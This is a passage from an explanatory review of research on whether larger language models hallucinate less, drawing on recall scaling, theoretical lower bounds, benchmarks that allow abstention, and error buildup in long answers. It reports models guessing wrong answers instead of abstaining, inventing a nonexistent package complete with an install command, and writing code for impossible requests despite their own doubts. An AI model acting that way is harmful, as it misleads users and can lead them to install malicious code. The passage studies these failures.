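| 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds 35 points out of 100 on the common topic and only 13 on the rare one. The next tenfold increase adds 25 points on the common topic and 31 on the rare one, and the one after that adds 8 and 32. So scaling at first mostly improves recall of well-known subjects and, once those gains flatten out, mostly of obscure ones. On a test of well-known facts, scaling could therefore appear to have stopped working while models are still learning many rare facts.

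The last two rows go beyond the models used to fit the equation, so they are less certain. The largest model the team tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly what the equation predicts, but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention, where the equation predicts 0.56. The model is not dense, which may explain some of the shortfall.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, though the rounded coefficients they published give about 33 trillion. Either figure is at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Covering the topic better in the training data or letting the model look up references would also help.

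GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o on SimpleQA is consistent with this curve. If SimpleQA accuracy followed the curve for reference quality, which nobody has tested, a model would need to be about five times larger to gain that much. GPT-4.5 could plausibly be that much larger than GPT-4o, but neither model's size is public.

Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only the list, so the models had little opportunity to answer "I don't know." The equation therefore describes how much models know, not how they behave when they lack a fact.

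### A test of obscure facts

If the number of facts a model knows depends on its size, researchers should be able to estimate its size from how many facts it knows. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, tried this in April 2026 with a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. These probes are quiz questions, not the probes that researchers fit to a model's activations. The facts are "incompressible" because no procedure will produce, for example, the year in which a particular university opened, whereas a model can learn a skill like addition as one procedure that works on any pair of numbers.

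The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. One question in the first tier asks for the capital of Portugal, and one in the fourth asks for the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education. Many questions in the three most obscure tiers ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li assigned questions to tiers using six models of increasing capability. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model could answer it and the second could not. The seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

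Li then ran the test on 89 open-weight models, whose sizes are known because their developers publish the parameters. Scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size. Extending that line to closed models gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a figure that circulated widely on Twitter.

Two researchers posting as Benjamin and Lawrence on the forum LessWrong reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* (2026) and found two serious problems.

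The first problem was in the scoring. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and a refusal scored zero. Small models guess wrongly so often on hard questions that their average for a whole tier could be negative. According to Li's paper, these negative averages counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. Removing this floor lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with fewer than a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models with more than 500 billion. The line relating score to size became about twice as steep, so a few extra points at the top of the scale implied a much smaller difference in size. The line also fitted the models less closely.

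The second problem was flawed questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 questions (9%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the ones about researchers. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Another question listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, though his most cited work is on databases.

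Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the difference as evidence that the method is too sensitive to arbitrary choices to measure closed models, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li agreed in a reply below the post, explaining that AI agents had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before release. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, depending on the scoring rule and the choice of models.

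Li has since revised the work. Wrong answers no longer lose points, so scores can't be negative and the floor has no effect. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and now reports a range for each closed model instead of a single number. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, which is too wide to be very useful.

### What survived the critique

The evidence on whether larger models store more knowledge comes from models whose sizes are public, so the failed size estimates matter little to this question. Three of Li's findings about those models held up under every check Benjamin and Lawrence tried.

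In the revised version, which covers 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounts for 91% of the variation in knowledge scores. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The gain is about 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the seventh, much as we would expect from Smith and colleagues' curve.

The test's design probably exaggerates this relationship. Li selected questions that a more capable model could answer and a less capable one could not, and the more capable model was usually also larger. But SimpleQA did not select its questions that way, and among ten open-weight models with published scores on it, size accounted for 90% of the variation.

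Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so they take much less computation to run than dense models of the same total size. DeepSeek V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Li found that the total number of parameters accounts for 67% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with 41% for the number used per token.

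Benjamin and Lawrence think this comparison overstates the difference, because most of the models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters at a time, and a trend is hard to detect across so narrow a range. They still confirmed that a model with about 600 billion parameters in total has the knowledge of a 600-billion-parameter dense model rather than a 37-billion-parameter one. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that storage capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3 in models with 32 experts that used under 9% of their parameters at a time. Developers can therefore add a lot of factual knowledge without a matching increase in the compute needed for each answer.

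The third finding is that models of a given size have not become more knowledgeable over time. Some researchers have proposed a "densing law" that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores on Li's test would rise by about 15 points a year among models of the same size. The actual trend among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 was less than 2 points a year, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, models of the same size improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

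Benjamin and Lawrence caution that this does not refute the densing law in general, since the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts. But it suggests that the training improvements that made small models much better at reasoning have done little to improve their recall of facts. This would be expected if capacity were the main constraint, but it is also possible that developers have not tried to teach small models obscure facts.

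Newer models could have improved without scoring higher if they decline to answer more often when unsure, because the revised scoring counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, compared with 73.5% for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. But refusals are unlikely to explain the flat trend among open-weight models, because Benjamin and Lawrence found the same trend under the original scoring, which scored a refusal higher than a wrong answer.

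## Could enough pretraining remove hallucination altogether?

Theoretical work suggests that pretraining alone will not eliminate hallucination, even though larger models store more facts. Some facts are so rare in text that even an ideal learner would never have encountered them, yet pretraining still trains a model to produce statements of that kind. The same work shows that a system can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

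### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) studied arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has never seen the post can't distinguish it from the many false but equally plausible posts about other lunches.

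To estimate how many such facts a corpus omits, they used a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 butterflies, 50 of which belong to species that appear only once in the record. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is because each of those 50 butterflies, but none of the other 950, would have belonged to a new species if it had been recorded last, and the next butterfly should be much like the ones already recorded.

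The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. In further text of the same kind, about 20% of birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the corpus omits. If a model imitates the text faithfully, about 20% of its birthday statements will also be about such people. The model has no information about their birthdays, so nearly all of these statements will be false, and its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%.

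These errors concern the birthdays missing from the corpus. An ideal learner would remember the 200 birthdays that appear once, which are used here only to estimate how many others are missing. Real models are likely to do worse, because they usually need many exposures to learn a fact.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small corrections

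The corrections are negligible when the training set is large and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. Miscalibration here means the mismatch between the probabilities a model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in the text. A model could avoid hallucinating by only repeating statements from its training data, but it would then give zero probability to a fifth of new birthday statements and so predict text poorly.

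The limit can't be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple learner that memorizes its training data, is almost perfectly calibrated, and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in that data.

More data helps only if it lowers the share of facts that appear exactly once, and it may not. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many large collections, the share of such items stays roughly constant as the collection grows. New text repeats some old facts but also adds new rare ones.

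### Producing a statement and checking one

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended this argument to other kinds of error. They compared producing a statement with the apparently easier task of answering yes or no to the question "Is this output valid?" A model that often fails at the second task, they showed, must also make errors when it generates text:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

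The terms are:

- **err** is the probability that the base model produces an error.
- **err_iiv** is how often the model misclassifies statements when used as a checker ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. The checker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones.
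- **δ** is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model produces statements that the checker accepts and how often the training text contains them.

The proof considers the checker's two kinds of mistake. The checker accepts an erroneous statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the checker's.

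If the checker rejects valid statements, the training text contains statements that the model gives low probability. When δ is small, the model must produce low-probability statements about as often as they appear in the text. Few of these can be valid and the rest must be errors, because there are only |V| valid statements and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Consider a person whose birthday never appears in the corpus. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A calibrated model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects them all. It is correct about every wrong date and mistaken about the right one. Since right dates make up half the test, err_iiv is 1/2. No statement passes the threshold, so δ is zero:

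err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. If such people account for 20% of birthday statements and the model knows all the other birthdays, err_iiv is 10% and the minimum error rate is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, almost the same as the Good–Turing result.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version of the lower bound for models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". This version subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the examples contain a fact that appears only once, the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19% with a billion examples, but only about 8% with a million.

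### Which errors scale can reduce

Unseen facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues also list poor models, problems that are too hard to compute, questions unlike the training data, and mistakes in the training text. These causes should respond differently to scale:

| Cause | Example | More parameters | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | A birthday missing from the corpus | No help | Helps if the new text includes the fact |
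| Poor model | Ungrammatical output from a very simple model | Often help | Often helps |
| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Unfamiliar questions | Whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead | May help | Helps if it covers similar questions |
| Mistakes in the text | A popular conspiracy theory | No reliable help | Helps if the new text is more accurate |

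A poor model is one that cannot represent a pattern or has not learned it well. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. Models that take more of the sentence into account don't have this problem.

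A model can improve without getting larger. DeepSeek-V3 made an error counting letters in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error by spelling the word out letter by letter.

Larger models may invent fewer references. Most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Smith and colleagues later found that larger models recall references much more accurately, which fits this explanation.

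### How realistic the assumptions are

The argument depends on calibration, which there is good reason to expect in base models. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one slightly raises or lowers the probability of all the statements the checker accepts. If δ were large, training could reduce the loss by making that simple adjustment. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated on four-option multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. But calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free writing, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their form of calibration is impractical to measure for many models.

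Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple word-prediction models on 10,000 film records and varying how often the records repeated. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, and higher miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

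They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. In T5-Small, a small language model fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

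These experiments support the theory, but they don't offer an obvious way to stop chatbots from hallucinating. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text the models wrote without being asked a question. A model can improve on that measure by writing more often about facts it has learned well, which doesn't help a user who asks about an obscure person. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the language models among them learned the test facts in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

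The theory also simplifies the problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. Real corpora do have errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to push error rates above the theory's minimum. Kalai and Vempala also assume that each document contains one fact, but concede that models might hallucinate less with real documents, which contain many.

The 2025 proof also assumes a fixed, finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or erroneous. This suits birthdays, which have many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer for each right one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the inequality doesn't guarantee a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. Longer answers fit the assumption poorly because a biography with one wrong date counts as an error just as much as one that is entirely invented.

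The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Scientists don't consider every untested hypothesis equally plausible, and a good model shouldn't either. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) replaces this assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model will average one hallucination there for every discovery. If the chance is 10%, it will average nine.

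They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers were newer than the training data, and models rediscovered more of them when more of their training facts appeared only once. So the missing facts that cause hallucinations also leave room for discoveries, and a developer who suppresses every statement that wasn't in the training data would prevent both hallucinations and discoveries.

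### Where the argument does not apply

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to stronger claims is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful.

A system that can say "I don't know" avoids errors only if it abstains more often than the text it learned from. A calibrated base model outputs "I don't know" only as often as such statements appear in its training text, and people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. In the birthday example, a model that abstained on all the unseen 20% would have a δ of about 20%, which would reduce the minimum error rate to zero.

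Such a model would be miscalibrated only in the sense that it no longer matched the training text. Its confidence could still match its accuracy, which is what calibration usually means. The theory therefore leaves open whether post-training can teach a model to recognize when it doesn't know something and say so. Kalai and colleagues argue, however, that common tests discourage this by rewarding guesses.

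Miscalibration does not guarantee truthfulness either. A model that answered "1 January" whenever it did not know someone's birthday would be badly miscalibrated, and those answers would almost always be wrong.

The argument also doesn't cover facts that recur often or that a model can derive. Einstein's birthday appears many times in any large corpus, so a model with enough capacity can learn it. A model can work out that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has written that down. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on either kind of fact. Derivation can go much further than arithmetic. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

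### Broader claims that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more sweeping conclusion by a different method. Its proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof starts with a numbered list of models, including every stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. In a variation of the proof, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

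Adding parameters or data doesn't help, because the larger model is already somewhere on the list. But the proof shows only that there is some set of correct answers on which every listed model would make mistakes, and that set is built specifically to contradict the models. It doesn't show that they must make mistakes on questions about birthdays or medicines. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem doesn't apply to models that consult outside sources of knowledge.

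The paper also gives more natural examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. The number of strings doubles with each extra character, so for long enough strings no existing model could finish the list. This is a real limit on computation, but a model could simply say that the list is too long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replied that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users will see an error less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough accurate training data, a learner can make the probability of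 hallucination as small as one likes, even if the correct answers are as difficult as those Xu and colleagues constructed.

The learner in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes questions and answers, so it needs examples of nearly every question people are likely to ask. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10^28 strings of 20 characters, whereas developers train current models on something like 10^13 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the amount of data required can be huge, and say that realistic assumptions about language would reduce it. Their result is a good answer to the diagonal argument, but it does not show that developers could collect enough text to cover rare facts.

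Other research studies breadth, meaning how much of the range of valid statements a model can produce. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language can eventually produce new valid ones. Das and Srivastava (2026, *Innovation*) report that they found it can. But according to Kalai and colleagues, this and related work shows that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones.

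A cautious learner can avoid errors but may miss valid answers. Suppose the examples are 12, 24 and 60, and the hidden rule is "multiples of n" for some number n. A learner that produces only multiples of 12 will never be wrong, because these fit every rule consistent with the examples. But if the rule is "multiples of 2", it will never produce valid answers such as 14.

Das and Srivastava applied a similar idea to Kalai and Vempala's theory. They proved that, if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and few of them are, any model that produces unseen statements will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements. But equal likelihood is the theory's weakest assumption, and a model that can tell plausible statements from implausible ones can do better. Das and Srivastava also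 suggest that feedback on a model's output, which their framework leaves out, could reduce hallucination while still letting the model say new things.

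## Do larger models make fewer false statements?

Larger models store more facts, so they should give fewer wrong answers unless they also guess more often. To measure guessing fairly, researchers need tests that don't penalize a model for answering "I don't know". On those tests, a model's size is a poor predictor of how often it guesses. Long answers need separate tests because a model rarely abstains halfway through a biography, and one false claim can lead to another.

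### Short questions, with permission to abstain

The largest test of this kind is Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues produced its 6,000 questions with an automated system built on GPT-5. The system wrote questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Models answer from memory and may abstain. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is wrong and "25" is partly correct, which counts as neither right nor wrong.

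When the test came out in November 2025, the models with the highest accuracy were not the ones that guessed least. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Model | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

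Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least capable and presumably the smallest model in Anthropic's 4.5 series, gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5, but also less than half as many wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet guessed 48% of the time. The Claude 3 models showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA, where Opus gave more correct answers than Haiku and also more wrong ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models, so open-weight models are better evidence. Artificial Analysis plots their accuracy and guessing rates against their total parameters. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly increased with size, and that two very large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, were the most accurate. But larger models did not consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest guessing rates at the time, 51%. According to Jackson and colleagues, this gave it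 a better net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with only 9 billion parameters, also had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones.

### The standings a year later

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test. The firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 79% in about a year understates the real improvement.

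The table below shows four leading models on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figures for the Gemini models and the net score and guessing rate of Claude Opus 5.5. The wrong-answer rates, Opus's accuracy and the guessing rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from published figures. For example, Fable's net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it answered 12% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives its guessing rate of 57%.

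| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Guessing rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly. Argon answers far fewer correctly but gives only about a sixth as many wrong answers. If Fable guessed as rarely as Argon, its wrong-answer rate would be below 1%, although it would probably also withhold some correct answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable because its guessing rate is measured only on the hardest fifth of the questions, where it may be harder to tell a real memory from a plausible guess.

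A model with more knowledge can also make more false statements. Carbon answers 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but its wrong-answer rate is about twice as high because it guesses more often.

The guessing rate can also change while a model's size stays the same. Carbon's guessing rate is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a guessing rate of 8%, the third lowest that Artificial Analysis lists. Its wrong-answer rate is therefore at most 8%, lower than Fable's. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must be abstaining on most of the test.

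So scaling reliably adds knowledge, but models also differ in how often they guess. Those differences don't follow model size, and they are often large enough to outweigh the added knowledge.

### Requests that nobody could fulfil

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) also tested whether models recognize their limits, using 270 programming requests that no one could satisfy. The 17 open-weight models tested had 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests required something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a data stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that doesn't exist. The right response was to point out the problem. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model wrote code as though the request made sense, even if it first expressed some doubt.

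The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In most of the rest, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. On 91 similar requests that were possible to fulfill, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so their low refusal rate on the impossible requests wasn't a sensible precaution against refusing too much.

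Larger models did much better on one kind of request than on the other:

| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent software | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The figures are hallucination rates, and the last column covers a subset of the nonexistent software. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, hallucinated on all 22 requests in that subset. When asked about a nonexistent JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. This can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it.

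Scale probably helps less here because no web page says that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist, whereas many textbooks explain that a famous problem has no solution. A model would have to know the real packages well enough to notice that this one isn't among them.

The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so part of the improvement may come from newer training methods rather than size. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models with up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision, which may have made them perform worse.

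Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, but their results conflict. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the impossible requests, and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, both hallucinated on 46%, even though the larger one ran at full precision. The larger model was slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but no better on nonexistent software (80% against 79%).

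MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, was the only model to improve substantially on prompts about nonexistent software, with a hallucination rate of 31%. But on 28 of its 361 prompts, it was still reasoning when it reached the output limit and gave no answer. Models hallucinated more often on requests presented as examples for internal documentation (64%) than on those that began with the user saying they were learning the language (43%). Each request had only one wording, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

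Models handled invented things better in a smaller test. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about nonexistent research papers and artworks, and about obscure real ones. Models abstained more often when the item was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess, while invented ones don't appear at all. That might also explain why models had trouble with fake packages, whose names often combine familiar parts such as "dotenv", the name of a real package.

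### What earlier studies found

Older research gave three different impressions of what happens as models grow. The most pessimistic came from TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), a test with questions about topics where misconceptions are popular, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Larger models did worse because they were better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites TruthfulQA as one of the closest precedents for finding that larger models are less reliable.

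TruthfulQA exposed a weakness of pretraining, but it mainly tested base models such as GPT-3, and current chatbots have gone through extensive post-training. Its questions were also chosen because many people get them wrong, whereas most factual questions don't have a popular wrong answer.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Larger models were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format.

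This is compatible with the high guessing rates on AA-Omniscience, because even a well-calibrated model may answer when its confidence is low. Dasu and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. In 19% of hallucinations, the response warned that the request might be impossible or the package might not exist, but still included the code. This happened in 29% of hallucinations from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, and in 4% of those from the two oldest models. The better models seem to have detected more of the problems, but they didn't always act on them.

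The third study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), found that earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Their larger successors, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Both size and post-training had changed, so the study doesn't show that size alone caused the increase in wrong answers.

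Later results suggest that the trend was not inevitable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a guessing rate of 88% on the first version of AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the second. The questions have changed, but not enough to explain an 84-point difference. Developers can evidently train models to abstain, and they now have more reason to. Artificial Analysis uses the test in its widely followed index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and not guessing for 5%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

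Two other leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, still guess half the time. Ravichander and colleagues (2025), cited by Fan and colleagues, found that larger models generally hallucinate less on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where the model should refuse.

### How errors build up in long answers

A model has one chance to be wrong when it answers a short question, but may have dozens when it writes a biography. Each new word depends on the words already written, so a model that has put someone at the wrong university may then invent a thesis supervisor there. Kushal Chakrabarti studied this effect in July 2026 and concluded that reliability "scales inversely" with size.

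The study tested 11 open-weight models from three families, including six Qwen3 models from Alibaba with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to three sets of prompts: 64 requests for biographies, prompts on 401 open-ended topics from a test called LongFact++, and prompts about 48 people, places and other subjects that had come up in real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's Claude then split each answer into separate claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported, using web search for the first two sets and a fixed collection of web pages for the third.

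For each model, Chakrabarti fitted a curve relating the chance that a claim is unsupported to its position in the answer. The fit allows for some topics being harder than others. It gives the error rate at the start of a typical answer and the relative increase by the end. Raising the starting rate by that percentage gives the error rate at the end: for the smallest Qwen3 model on LongFact++, 63% × 1.14 is about 72%. The results for all six sizes are:

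| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Relative increase | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 49% | 2.1 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 87% | 2.7 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 97% | 2.7 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 82% | 2.2 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 153% | 3.1 |

The paper bases its argument on the relative increase in errors over the course of an answer, which is about 11 times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model is wrong much less often at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the beginning. Over whole answers, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest model to 75% for the biggest.

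The relative increase also exaggerates the difference. A model that starts with 63% of its claims unsupported can get at most 59% worse before it reaches 100%, while one that starts at 11% could get nine times worse. The paper's most striking number, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from the biographies, where Qwen3 1.7B starts at 90% and has almost no room to get worse. Its error rate rises to about 95%, while that of the 32-billion-parameter model rises from 14% to about 45%.

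The last column of the table compares the models more fairly because it uses odds, which have no ceiling. The odds are the chance that a claim is unsupported divided by the chance that it is supported. They grow more over the course of an answer in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one, so the effect isn't only an artefact of the arithmetic. But the trend is uneven, because the odds grow by about the same amount at 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters. In percentage points, the increase is 9 for the smallest model, 23 at 4 billion parameters and 17 for the largest.

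Chakrabarti measured how one error leads to another by comparing claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, using only answers that contained both kinds. In Qwen3 0.6B, 80% of claims after an error were unsupported, compared with 74% after a supported claim. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 50% and 29%. An unsupported claim was therefore 1.7 times as likely after an error in the larger model, and only 1.1 times as likely in the smaller one. But the larger model was still much more likely to follow an error with a supported claim (50% of the time, compared with 20%).

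The title is therefore half right. In larger models, the error rate tends to grow by a larger factor over the course of an answer. But if "reliability" means how much of an answer one can believe, it improves with scale in this study. The opening of a larger model's answer can still make the rest seem more accurate than it is. A reader who finds about one in nine of Qwen3 32B's first few claims unsupported should expect more than one in four to be unsupported by the end.

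Larger models did not always do better, either. On the subjects from real conversations, 42% of Qwen3 14B's claims were supported, compared with 37% of Qwen3 32B's.

### Why errors might multiply

Chakrabarti's explanation starts by comparing a model with a stronger one from the same family, which the paper calls an oracle. At each point in the answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. Their disagreement about a token x is:

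δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

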